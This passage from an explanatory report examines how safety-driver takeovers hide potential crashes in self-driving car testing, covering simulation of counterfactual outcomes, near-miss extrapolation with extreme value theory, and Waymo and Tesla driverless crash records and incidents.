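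Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, measured this error in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Real roads can't provide the correct answer, because nobody can drive through the same moment twice. In CARLA, the researchers could run each scene three times:

- with the car's original movement and an event, such as another car emerging from a side street;
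- with the same event but a different movement, such as braking or accelerating, which gives the correct answer;
- with the different movement and no event.

In 186 such cases, two publicly released world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, predicted one second of video for the second run. A score of 1 means the event appears as it should, and 0 means the video resembles the run without it. On one measure of image similarity, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31. On another, they scored 0.33 and 0.24. On average, the predicted videos were closer to the run without the event on both measures.

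The researchers then gave the models evidence from the recorded continuation. They estimated the distance to each visible surface, worked out how those surfaces would look from the car's new position, and used the world model to fill in the rest. This raised the scores to between 0.64 and 0.70 without retraining either model. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but even a better model would have no information about a particular van that was missing from its data.

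Waymo's 2020 method avoids simulating an empty street because it starts with everyone's recorded positions after the takeover, but those people may have been responding to the safety driver. Zhang and colleagues do not test for such responses. Every other vehicle in their scenes follows a fixed script whatever the car does. They argue that this is acceptable for about a second, because human drivers need roughly that long to react. If the takeover happens several seconds before a possible collision, a simulation needs both the recorded events and simulated people who can respond to new events.

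### Checking a simulator against real outcomes

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these methods can predict if a particular car would have collided if the safety driver had not taken over. Most of the available evidence concerns individual parts of the simulation.

The car's own movement is the easiest part of the simulation to check. Waymo uses closed-course tests to confirm, for example, that its simulated cars brake as hard as its real ones. Such tests have to cover the quantities the simulation will be used for, so an engineer who has checked only a car's path can't assume that its impact speeds are right. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulator with a real vehicle during extreme turns. The largest angle between the direction the vehicle faced and the direction it moved was about 85 degrees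 in simulation and 87.6 in reality. Yet the simulator gave between 3.5 and 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of the real body roll. The simulated vehicle was faster, which could explain some of the extra acceleration, but a faster vehicle should also lean more.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses a real failure, from false alarms, when it produces a failure that would not happen in reality. Although 94% of the studies report some measurement or validation, only 61 of them, about a quarter, use more than one category of measures (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). Even these broader comparisons do not show which differences would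 change whether a system passes a test.

Wrongly clearing even a small share of takeovers can hide many contacts. If the Phoenix simulations wrongly cleared only one disengagement in 1,000, they missed about 27 contacts, as many as they found. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 randomly chosen disengagements with known outcomes, and no misses among them, to show that the error rate is lower than one in 1,000. Many disengagements are obviously harmless, so engineers could concentrate on the risky ones, but the outcomes of those are also the hardest to know.

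Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, come closest to a check against real outcomes. They combine a small number of real tests with a much larger number of simulated ones. In the small set, every real test has a simulated twin, and the difference between the twins shows how far the simulator is off. In simple form:

estimate = real average + β × (simulated average over the large set − simulated average over the twins)

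Suppose the shortest time to collision averages 4.0 seconds in the real tests and 4.5 seconds in their simulated twins, so the simulator is too optimistic by 0.5 seconds. The average over the large set of simulations is 4.2 seconds. If β, the weight given to the simulations, is 1, the real-world estimate is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7 seconds.

How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the real and simulated results. With n real tests and k extra simulations, and the best choice of β, the method multiplies the variance of the estimate by

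1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)

With 100 real tests, 10,000 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results, the estimate is as precise as one from about 500 real tests. With a correlation of 0.3, that falls to about 110, so a poor simulator adds little precision, though it also does little harm to the estimate.

Luo and colleagues found that the method made estimates more precise in tests on driving data and a four-legged robot. They say that it is only one part of validation and that rare, extreme results are not its focus. Takeovers pose a more basic problem because nobody saw how the drive would have ended, so a takeover has no real twin. Twins are available only for uninterrupted drives, and the method assumes that these are a fair sample of all situations. Informative censoring violates the same assumption in the Kaplan-Meier estimator.

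Engineers could still learn a lot from pretend takeovers, in which they choose a moment in an uninterrupted drive, hide everything after it and compare the simulator's prediction with what happened. The best moments to choose would be close encounters in which the safety driver did not step in, and the last few seconds before actual collisions. Driverless trips are especially useful because no safety driver interrupts the dangerous moments. If a simulator failed to predict real collisions, engineers would have little reason to trust its predictions that other drives would have ended safely without a takeover.

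For robot arms, no published study appears to have replayed stopped trials in this way. Simulating them could be harder in some respects, since the result may depend on friction or on how a soft object bends. But engineers in a laboratory can often repeat the moment itself, which is impossible on a road. They can put the arm and the objects back where they were when the operator pressed stop, replace a person's hand with a dummy, and let the robot continue. When the arm is simulated, as it was for the eight supervisors in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, researchers could save its exact state at every takeover, then continue each attempt without the person to see whether the robot would have recovered.

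## Estimating crashes from near misses

Researchers who study traffic conflicts use near misses to estimate crash rates on roads with few recorded crashes. They mainly need to know how far away the obstacle was and how fast the car was closing on it. Their methods could estimate how many collisions are missing from a test fleet's record without simulating any takeovers, which would require sensor recordings, the driving software and a model of everyone nearby. However, takeovers also distort the measurements of distance and closing speed.

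### Time to collision and required deceleration

Two simple quantities describe how urgent a takeover was:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

required deceleration = closing speed² / (2 × distance)

Time to collision is the time left before contact if the car and the obstacle keep their speed and direction. Required deceleration is the steady braking that would just avoid contact if the obstacle keeps its speed. The table gives both for three takeovers in front of a stopped object. The last column shows the braking needed if the car starts slowing down half a second later.

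| Speed | Distance | Time to collision | Required deceleration | After a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 2 s | 3.75 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 15 m | 1 s | 7.5 m/s² | 15 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

Each row counts as one disengagement. In the first, the software could have waited another half second and still stopped with firm braking. In the second, it would have needed nearly all the braking the tyres can deliver, and half a second later no car could have stopped in time. The third has the same time to collision as the first but needs twice the braking.

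Time to collision can also make a harmless event look alarming. Suppose a car brakes gently at 2 m/s² and stops one metre behind a parked van. Its time to collision falls to one second when it is two metres away and moving at 2 m/s, although the deceleration then required is only 1 m/s². At junctions, the measure can miss a dangerous event, because two cars that cross paths a fraction of a second apart may never be on a collision course, which makes their time to collision infinite. Researchers then often use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* uses it for 4,189 lane changes.

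A company's logs normally have the data for all of these measures, and California's new hard-braking reports include enough data to calculate time to collision and required deceleration.

### Extrapolating to contact

Extreme value theory estimates the chance of events more extreme than any on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any they have measured. In traffic research, the extreme event is a time to collision of zero.

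The analyst takes the lowest time to collision in each conflict, chooses a threshold such as one second, and keeps only the conflicts that went below it. The exceedance, y, is how far below the threshold a conflict went. A near miss that got down to 0.7 seconds has an exceedance of 0.3 seconds, and contact is an exceedance of one second. The analyst then fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for the far end of a set of data:

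chance that an exceedance reaches y = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, describes how widely the exceedances spread, and the shape, ξ, describes how quickly the largest ones become rare. If ξ is negative, exceedances can't be larger than σ/|ξ|.

Suppose a fleet has 40 conflicts under one second in 100,000 miles, and the fitted scale is 0.3 seconds. The predicted number of crashes is 40 times the chance that an exceedance reaches one second.

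| Shape | Chance that a near miss ends in contact | Predicted crashes in 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.7% | 0.69 |
| −0.2 | 0.4% | 0.16 |
| −0.3 | 0 | None |

With a shape of −0.3, the limit on exceedances is exactly one second, so the curve ends at the point of contact. All three values are plausible. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) reports shapes between −0.15 and −0.34 from combining repeated simulations of five junctions in Leeds.

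Forty near misses are too few to choose between the rows. The standard error of the shape ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, or 0.13 here, so an estimate of −0.2 is compatible with either of the other two values. Reducing the error to 0.05 would require about 250 near misses, or 640,000 miles at the same rate. Raising the threshold to two seconds would give more events sooner, but many of them would be ordinary driving, which may follow a different curve. Analysts usually look for a range of thresholds over which the estimated shape stays steady.

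### How takeovers trim the tail

If the true shape is −0.1, the car on its own would have 0.69 crashes per 100,000 miles, and six or seven of its 40 near misses would go below half a second. If safety drivers always take over at half a second and stop the car getting any closer, the log still contains 40 near misses, but the worst six or seven all end at 0.5 seconds. A curve with the same average and spread as these trimmed data has a shape of about −0.47 and a scale of 0.35. It ends 0.74 seconds below the near-miss threshold, short of contact. The predicted number of crashes is therefore zero, because the safety drivers cut short the near misses that affect the prediction most.

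In real takeovers, the car often keeps closing on the obstacle while the human starts to brake. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which a car with driver assistance was rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead. In 40% of them, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the takeover. The lowest time to collision recorded therefore depends partly on how quickly the human braked, and a slow driver can even make the software look worse than it is.

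The first remedy is to stop measuring when the driver first touches the controls. This removes the human's braking from the data, but the value at that moment still isn't the lowest the car would have reached alone. The analyst should therefore treat each takeover as a censored extreme. If the exceedance was 0.5 seconds when the driver took over, we know only that it would have reached at least 0.5 seconds. When fitting the model, an uninterrupted near miss contributes the probability of its exact exceedance, while a takeover contributes the probability of an exceedance at least as large as the one recorded.

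With the idealised drivers above and enough data, this would recover the right curve. It would also estimate q, the chance that a takeover prevented a crash, for each takeover. With a shape of −0.1, q is 1.7% for a takeover at one second, 11% at half a second and 31% at a quarter of a second. A plain count of takeovers weights them all equally.

This fitting method has the same problem as the Kaplan-Meier estimator: it assumes that interrupted conflicts would have continued like uninterrupted ones that got equally close. Wang and Zhou have direct evidence against this assumption in driver-assistance cars. They studied 1,887 approaches to a vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in a disengagement. They compared each approach with what a model of human braking predicted from the car's position one second earlier. Disengagement was more likely when the car was closing faster than the model predicted,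 even after they adjusted for how urgent the situation already was. Including this difference improved their predictions of disengagement only slightly, but the effect suggests that drivers interrupt the approaches in which the system is braking too little.

Required deceleration can reveal the worst of these errors. At 15 m/s, a takeover half a second from a stopped object leaves 7.5 metres and requires braking at 15 m/s², which is beyond any ordinary car. If the software had not begun to brake and had no room to swerve, q is 100%, rather than the 11% for near misses in general, which include many where the car was already braking hard. Analysts could count such cases as collisions, fit the curve to the rest, and simulate forward from the takeovers whose outcome is still uncertain. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson found that extrapolation was more robust when they measured how close the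 car came to the point where no manoeuvre could prevent a collision, instead of how close it came to the collision itself.

None of these corrections helps if the car never detected the obstacle. In about 30% of the rapid approaches Wang and Zhou studied, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. The time to collision would be wrong or impossible to calculate from those signals. Near misses caused by poor perception are therefore especially likely to be missing from statistics based on the car's own perception, unless someone checks the video or uses separate sensors.

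### Checks against real crashes

Researchers have tested extreme value predictions mainly on human drivers, with mixed results. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, predicted right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights from eight hours of observation. At seven of the 12, the prediction fell within the confidence interval from historical crash counts. They calculated that they would need three to six weeks of observation to match the precision of four years of crash records.

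A driving simulator allows a cleaner test because nobody has to prevent the collisions. In *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, Farah and Azevedo (2017) analysed 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres by 100 drivers on simulated two-lane roads. Nine of the manoeuvres ended in a head-on collision. Farah and Azevedo left those nine out, fitted the curve to the near misses, and checked whether it predicted the collisions.

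| Threshold | Predicted collisions | Actual collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 8.1 | 9 |
| 0.5 s | 3.1 | 9 |
| 1 s | 1.4 | 9 |
| 1.5 s | 0.6 | 9 |

The prediction at a threshold of 0.25 seconds was very accurate, but the researchers could identify it as the best only because they knew the actual crash figure. The usual checks favoured thresholds between about 0.5 and 1.1 seconds, where the predictions were three to six times too low. An analyst whose fleet has had no crashes would have only those checks for choosing a threshold.

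Farah and Azevedo also tried block maxima, a version of the method that uses the worst moment from each block of data (here, each manoeuvre). It predicted about eight collisions, compared with the nine that occurred. They then applied their models to 100 new drivers, whose 562 manoeuvres also included nine collisions. Block maxima predicted about three. The threshold method predicted 1.4 in its simple form and 16.3 when it allowed for speeds and gaps. Some of the error arose because speeds differed between the two experiments, but a new version of driving software or a new city would also change conditions.

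Liu and colleagues tested whether simulated near misses could predict crash rates at five junctions in Leeds, where police had recorded a total of 17 crashes between vehicles in three years. They simulated an hour of morning traffic at each junction five times, with simulated drivers that had learned from recordings of real ones. When they fitted each run separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates. When they combined the runs before fitting, only three did, and the prediction for one junction fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01.

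Even five out of five is weak evidence, because the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all of them. The simulated drivers also crashed occasionally, and scaling up those crashes gave estimates of zero at some junctions and 47,304 a year at another, where the real figure was 2.67. A simulator can apparently produce fairly realistic near misses even when its crashes are very unrealistic.

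*A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026) estimates crash rates from four hours of video of a crossing in Athens. The estimates range from 0.17 to 1.90 crashes a year, depending on the curve fitted. The preferred curve gives 0.57, the same as the recorded rate. However, the paper calibrates the conversion from risk to crashes against an "anchor", apparently the site's own crash record, so the match is not an independent test and is less informative than the elevenfold spread between curves.

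Crash records are incomplete. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that about 60% of American crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. At that rate, a correct prediction of the number of these crashes would look too high, because it would be two and a half times the number in police records.

For rear-end crashes, the evidence conflicts. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, found that estimates from a 250,000-kilometre field test were reasonable compared with crash statistics. But *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014), which used recordings of ordinary drivers, found a severe discrepancy between near misses and crashes in which the driver hit the vehicle ahead. Farah and Azevedo think the driver's state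 may explain why their overtaking results looked better. A driver who is overtaking knows a car may be coming, whereas a driver who hits the car in front may not have been looking.

Extrapolating from near misses assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further, which is a serious problem for self-driving cars. If most near misses come from late braking and most crashes from failures to recognise something, near misses are poor evidence of how often the car will crash. The Uber software in Tempe never predicted that Elaine Herzberg would cross the car's path, so even a thousand successful stops for pedestrians on crosswalks would have been poor evidence of how it would respond to her.

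No published study appears to have predicted a self-driving fleet's crashes from its near misses and then compared the prediction with the fleet's crashes without safety drivers. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies extreme value theory to data from Waymo's sensors, but according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), this line of work uses the cars as moving traffic sensors to estimate the crash risk of city streets. Åsljung's *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* proposes monitoring the near misses of cars already on the road. In a fictional example, this greatly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe function, compared with waiting for actual events.

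### Maximum injury potential

Time to collision is a poor guide to how bad a crash would have been, because a car one second away from a parked van might be moving at 3 m/s or 30 m/s. Favaro and colleagues at Waymo say the company looks for minor events that could have been serious in slightly different circumstances. Kusano and Victor's maximum injury potential is one measure of how serious such an event could have been.

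At each moment of an encounter, the program projects both vehicles up to 1.5 seconds ahead. In each projection, either both vehicles continue as they are, or one of them speeds up, slows down or steers slightly, by about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. If a projection ends in a collision, the program estimates the chance of a serious injury from the vehicles' masses, speeds and angles. The encounter's score is the highest of these chances.

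Late braking hardly changes this score, because the worst projection usually starts before the braking does. In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the score was almost the same whether the turn ended in a crash or the turning car stopped just in time. A late takeover that prevents a crash should therefore leave most of the score intact.

If the safety driver slows down three seconds before a possible impact, the dangerous part of the encounter may never come within the 1.5-second window, and the score can be zero. Early takeovers can therefore keep both potential crashes and their likely severity out of the data.

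A high score also doesn't mean that a crash was likely. Steering with a sideways acceleration of 0.1 g moves a car about a metre sideways in 1.5 seconds, so ordinary oncoming traffic on a narrow road could score highly. To estimate the injuries that takeovers prevented, analysts have to multiply the chance of a crash by the chance of serious injury in a typical version of that crash, not the worst one. Suppose one takeover had an 11% chance of preventing a crash with a 2% risk of serious injury, and another had a 1.7% chance of preventing a crash with a 40% risk. The second takeover prevented about three times as much expected serious injury as the first.

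## What appeared when robotaxis ran without safety drivers

Researchers use simulations and near-miss statistics to estimate how many crashes safety drivers prevented. Once a company removes the safety drivers, crashes they would have prevented can happen, and researchers can compare the estimates with the actual crash record. But the company has to decide that the car is safe enough before that record exists.

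### The decision to remove the driver

According to Favaro and colleagues, Waymo judges a new version of its software by combining collision evidence from driverless miles with earlier versions, test miles with a safety driver, and simulations. A company preparing its first driverless trips has only the last two. Waymo also tests whether its cars can avoid collisions in sudden emergencies, and has run its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes.

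Favaro and colleagues describe a "credibility paradox" in comparing robotaxis with human drivers. Robotaxis record even the lightest contact, but people often don't report minor crashes, so the human data on these is poor. People do report serious crashes, but a robotaxi fleet has too few of them to give a reliable rate. Favaro and colleagues also warn that a good average can hide an unacceptable risk in one kind of situation, so Waymo sets criteria for individual events as well as overall rates.

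California requires companies to test in two stages before they offer a commercial service. A company must drive 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before it can apply to test without one. It has to drive these miles throughout the area and conditions in which it wants to operate, and it needs another 25,000 supervised miles to extend the permit to a new area or new conditions. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the 50,000 miles apply "at each phase", so the company must then drive another 50,000 without a safety driver. A legal summary by Inside Global Tech also gives a total of 100,000 miles.

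By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash imply only that the crash rate is probably below one per 16,700 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its cities is 3.9 injury crashes per million miles, or one per 256,000 miles. A car with that rate would have an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The chance would be 38% at five times that rate and 14% at ten times. To bring the upper bound down to the human rate, a company would need about 770,000 miles without an injury crash.

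The second 50,000 miles are more informative than the first because nobody in the car can step in. They still can't establish an injury rate, but they should reveal common failures. A fault that strands the car once every 10,000 miles has a 99% chance of appearing at least once.

Besides considering mileage, the California DMV requires a company to describe its safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. The company must explain how the evidence supports the argument but need not submit all of the evidence, which the DMV says "may be highly technical and voluminous". The rigor of the review therefore depends largely on how closely DMV staff question the company's summary.

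### Waymo's first million driverless miles

Schwall and colleagues' 2020 study gives a rough prediction of the contacts to expect without safety drivers, because it counted both the contacts that happened and those that engineers found by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Favaro and colleagues compared this prediction with Waymo's first million driverless miles.

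| | 2019, with simulated contacts | First million driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 6.1 million | 1 million |
| Contacts | 18 actual, 29 simulated | 20 actual |
| Contacts per million miles | 7.7 | 20 |
| Injuries | 17 contacts with at least a 10% chance of one | None reported |
| Crossing or turning contacts | 15 | None related to an intersection |
| Contacts with pedestrians or cyclists | 3 | None |

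The driverless cars had contacts 2.6 times as often as expected from the 2020 study. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They are 5.7 to 10.2 contacts per million miles for the study and 12 to 31 for the driverless cars.

The driverless contacts were mostly mild, though. Only two of the 20 were comparable to the crashes in a federal database of police-reported collisions in which at least one vehicle needed towing. Based on the 2019 data, contacts involving crossing, turning, pedestrians or cyclists would occur about three times per million miles. The driverless cars had no contacts at intersections or with vulnerable road users, but a fleet with the 2019 rate would also have none in a million miles about one time in 20, so the difference may be luck.

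None of this tests the simulator, because both the locations and the software had changed. The 2019 miles were all driven around Phoenix, while the driverless service ran in both Arizona and California. Waymo had also used the 2019 disengagements to improve its software. When engineers fix the failures a simulation reveals, its predictions tend to become wrong.

To test its simulator properly, a company would have to keep one software version unchanged, simulate that version's takeovers, and publish the expected number of contacts of each type and severity. It would then have to run the same version without safety drivers on the same streets at the same hours, and count contacts in the same way. If the predicted rate were 7.7 per million miles, two million miles would be enough to detect a large error in the total. Checking the prediction for serious crashes would take far more miles, and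 driverless fleets start small. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. By the time the fleet was large enough, the old software was long out of date. A company also can't responsibly leave a known dangerous fault in place just to test the simulator.

With safety drivers aboard in 2019, Waymo's cars had three contacts severe enough to set off an airbag, or 0.5 per million miles. Adding the five simulated contacts of that severity raises the rate to 1.3. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Phoenix is 1.35. The 2019 cars therefore look almost three times as safe as human drivers if the simulated contacts are left out, but about average if they are included.

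Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix had 0.28 airbag crashes per million miles up to the end of 2025, about a fifth of the 2019 estimate. The software may have improved a lot, the simulations may have been too pessimistic about serious crashes, or both. The 2019 estimate is based on only eight contacts, so it could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.6 per million miles. The human benchmark reflects the streets that the later driverless cars used.

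### Comparisons with human drivers

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million driverless miles. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The company has published more detail for the 170.7 million miles up to the end of 2025.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
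|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |

The serious-injury figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 38 expected from human drivers. The difference is largest at intersections, where Waymo had 10 injury crashes and the benchmark predicts 262. For rear-end crashes, the numbers are 57 and 102. In many of these, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo car from behind, which a safety driver could rarely have prevented in 2019 either.

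Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, made their own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers with data from 2021 to 2024. They read the narratives of 736 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22%. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

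The IIHS study is good evidence that Waymo's advantage isn't just a result of Waymo's own counting rules. But it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures, which no national rule requires companies to publish. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is also subjective. Teoh and colleagues say that reading every narrative will become impossible as fleets grow. Their findings apply only to Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage.

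The human benchmark has weaknesses too. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.65 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 73%. Both comparisons leave out freeways. The human average also includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone, so a car that beats it isn't necessarily safer than a careful driver.

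These comparisons also omit failures that don't end in a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine for half an hour. To match police data, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car.

### Failures that a person in the seat could have resolved

The following cases all involved driverless cars. Safety drivers may have quietly handled the same problems earlier, but this is an inference, and it is stronger for some cases than for others.

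Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics. They held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo shut down the service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Safety drivers probably resolved similar stops in earlier tests, since they could have driven each car through the junction in seconds. But no supervised test could have shown dozens of cars blocking a city at once, because each car would have had someone aboard to move it.

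In late April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down for a flooded road but drove into the water anyway, although its software had detected that it might be too deep. A safety driver would probably have stopped the car. However, the 2019 tests in Phoenix avoided heavy rain, so supervised testing may have missed this problem because the cars never drove in such conditions, rather than because safety drivers took over.

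**School buses.** American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped, then drove past. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had finished the update on 17 November. It reported no collisions in its recall filing.

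The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents came after the update. The update therefore didn't eliminate the fault, but it may still have helped, since the fleet was also growing quickly. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles to its published total in the first three months of 2026, though part of that came from including Atlanta for the first time. The company says it has received no school-bus citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the NTSB is investigating separately.

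Safety drivers had plausibly prevented such violations, because anyone who saw the car start to move past a stopped bus would brake. But a later software version may have introduced the fault, or it may have been too rare to show up in supervised testing. Waymo had driven 10.7 million driverless miles in Austin by the end of 2025. If the 19 violations all happened in those miles and nobody missed any, the rate was about one per 560,000 miles. At that rate, a company that drove only California's 50,000 supervised miles would have had less than a one in ten chance of seeing the fault even once.

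**Closed roads.** Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks, beginning in Phoenix in April 2026, according to HeadTopics. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company recalled thousands of robotaxis after some had driven past ramp-closure signs. More incidents followed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November and that the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo says these events caused no collisions or injuries.

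The inference is weaker here. Teoh and colleagues note that Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways between 2021 and 2024, so Waymo was sending them into conditions new to driverless operation. Supervised freeway tests may have included similar closures, or the cars may rarely have met one.

**Traffic officers.** Waymo issued a second recall in November 2026 after one of its cars had a collision. The car had been following an officer's directions at an intersection when something blocked its view of the officer. A safety driver would probably have remembered the directions, but it isn't known whether one had ever needed to.

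**Actions after a collision.** On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further. The next month, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision.

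Supervised testing is especially bad at revealing this kind of failure because a safety driver who feels the car hit someone will immediately take over, so the software almost never gets to choose what to do next. The usual simulations wouldn't have found it either. Schwall and colleagues graded only the first impact, and here the second movement was the one that mattered. If the software had this flaw during supervised testing, the safety drivers would have hidden it, but there is no evidence that a supervised Cruise car ever started to drive away from someone it had hit.

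It is harder to tell whether a safety driver would have made a difference in a Santa Monica collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone hit a nine-year-old girl, who suffered minor injuries. HeadTopics reports that NHTSA is considering whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. An attentive safety driver might have slowed down before the girl appeared, but might also have trusted the car because it was already well below the speed limit.

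### Tesla's gradual removal of monitors

Waymo has driven enough miles for a reasonable estimate of its crash rate, but Tesla is still far short. When Tesla's robotaxi service started in Austin in June 2025, each car had a safety operator, which Tesla calls a safety monitor, in the front passenger seat. On 22 January 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers without monitors in a few cars, which ran alongside the supervised ones (Geo News, *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*). *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that by August, all 170 Austin rides on a public tracker over two weeks, in 54 different cars, had no monitor. The tracker relies on volunteers, so it doesn't cover the whole fleet. That same month, a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, drove into a pothole in an Austin car park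 with a monitor aboard.

People saw another car following the robotaxi on some of the first driverless rides. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentions claims that the monitors had moved into these chase cars and might be able to intervene, but Tesla had not confirmed what the cars were for. If the claims were right, these rides were driverless by the usual definition but still supervised.

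Electrek calculated that Tesla's monitored cars had crashed about once every 62,500 miles in the first months, compared with once every 98,600 for Waymo. Tesla's figure comes from only four crashes in 250,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from one per 24,000 miles to one per 230,000. The Waymo figure divides all reported crashes by driverless miles alone, although some reports are duplicates or involve cars with test drivers. Electrek also points out that nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes the monitors prevented, which matters more than either rate.

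In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a Tesla critic who blogs as Motorhead (2026) counts 19 robotaxi crashes with monitors and 24 without in the company's reports to NHTSA up to the end of September 2026. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, which Motorhead presents as a deterioration, but mileage rose even faster. Tesla had reported 380,000 driverless miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), and Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September.

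| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Driverless miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 9 | About 0.4 million | About 24 |
| August and September | 15 | About 1.6 million | About 9 |

On these figures, the crash rate fell, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 11 to 45 crashes per million miles for the earlier rate and 5 to 15 for the later one. The cars had also spread to other cities in the meantime. The data don't show whether removing the monitors made the service more dangerous, because Tesla hasn't published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate for all the monitored cars.

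The median speed before impact was 1 mph across all 43 crash reports, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Tesla claims that nobody was injured in 3.11 million driverless miles up to mid-October. However, NHTSA's data include a September crash in Dallas. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Motorhead counts one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. Tesla may not count an unconfirmed claim as an injury, or a monitor may have been aboard in Dallas, which would exclude that crash from its driverless total. Public information doesn't show whether either explanation is correct.

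If Tesla's claim is true, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one injury crash per million miles, below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.9. But that benchmark comes from the streets Waymo drives on, and Tesla's cars may have driven on slower ones.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

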